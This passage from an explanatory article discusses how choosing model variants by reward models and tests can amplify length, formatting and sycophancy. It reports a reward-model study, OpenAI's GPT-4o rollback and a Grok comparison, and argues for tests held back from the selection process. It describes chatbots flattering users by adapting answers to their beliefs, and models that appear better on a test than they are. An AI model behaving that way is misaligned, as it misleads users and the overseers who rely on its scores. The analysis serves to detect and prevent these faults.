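The researchers also deleted a feature from an answer, such as its headers, and recorded how far the score fell. This method predicted changes less well than checking which answers the reward model would now score higher. Forecasts based on the drops in score explained 50% of the change overall and only 7% of the change in length. A reward model that gives higher scores for headers may also raise the scores of the long answers that contain them, so length increases too.

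Wang and colleagues also replaced the original reward model with each of three better ones. Quality, as rated by two stronger judge models, rose each time, but responses also became longer and more heavily formatted. Better feedback can thus improve a model while also increasing traits that nobody wanted.

The forecasts were less reliable for quality over a longer period. The researchers predicted how each alteration would change the gap between the reward and the stronger judges' scores. Their ranking of the six alterations was almost perfect early in training, with a correlation of 0.94. By the end of the runs, the correlation had fallen to −0.77, so a developer who judged the alterations after 30 steps would have ranked them wrongly. The ranking of the three real replacements did not reverse.

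The study covers one small model and traits that a program can count. Nobody has shown that the method can forecast sycophancy in a commercial chatbot. A developer could still do a similar calculation before changing a launch criterion. It would score its existing variants under the old and new criteria, then check which traits correlate with the difference between the two scores. With only ten variants, this would give only a rough estimate.

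### Keeping old versions

A developer who stores earlier versions of a model can measure slow changes and undo a bad choice. OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o, but this only partly worked because that version was still somewhat sycophantic.

Developers would have better options if they kept building on two or three variants instead of only the winner. A fault in one variant would then not reach every later model. But each extra variant needs its own training and testing, and all of them would still share any faults that come from the same base model or data.

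### Tests that play no part in the choice

The main objection to all these remedies is that a test for a defect becomes another selection criterion. If developers discard variants that fail a sycophancy test, the survivors may be less sycophantic, or they may be sycophantic only in ways the test misses. The same objection applies to the objective criteria that Harris suggests.

Suppose scores on a sycophancy test have a correlation of 0.6 with how sycophantic variants really are, and a developer keeps the best-scoring of ten. The winner scores 1.54 standard deviations better than average on the test but is only 0.92 better in reality. The test was worth using because it made the model less sycophantic, but the winner's score overstates the improvement, and would overstate it more with each further round of selection.

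A second test that the developer did not use to choose the winner would reveal the exaggeration. If this test were as good as the first and had unrelated flaws, the winner would score only 0.55 standard deviations better than average on it. Two tests of Grok show a similar contrast. Grok 4.20 was less sycophantic about simple facts than Grok 4, but it adapted its answers to users' beliefs about as often. It is unclear whether xAI used either test to choose between variants, but the test on simple facts alone would have made Grok 4.20 look better than it was.

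Wang and colleagues used a safeguard of this kind when they also scored every run with the original reward model, which none of the runs was training against. A company could do the same with prompts that it keeps from the engineers. Ideally, outsiders would run the test and report the results only after the company has chosen. New prompts for each release would also stop old ones from slipping into the training data.

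The company shouldn't ignore a bad result on a reserved test. But if it keeps rejecting variants until one passes, the test becomes part of the selection process. This happens slowly if the engineers learn only whether each variant passed, because each result gives them at most one bit of information. If they also see the answers that failed, they can train new variants to avoid those answers, and the company will need a new test.
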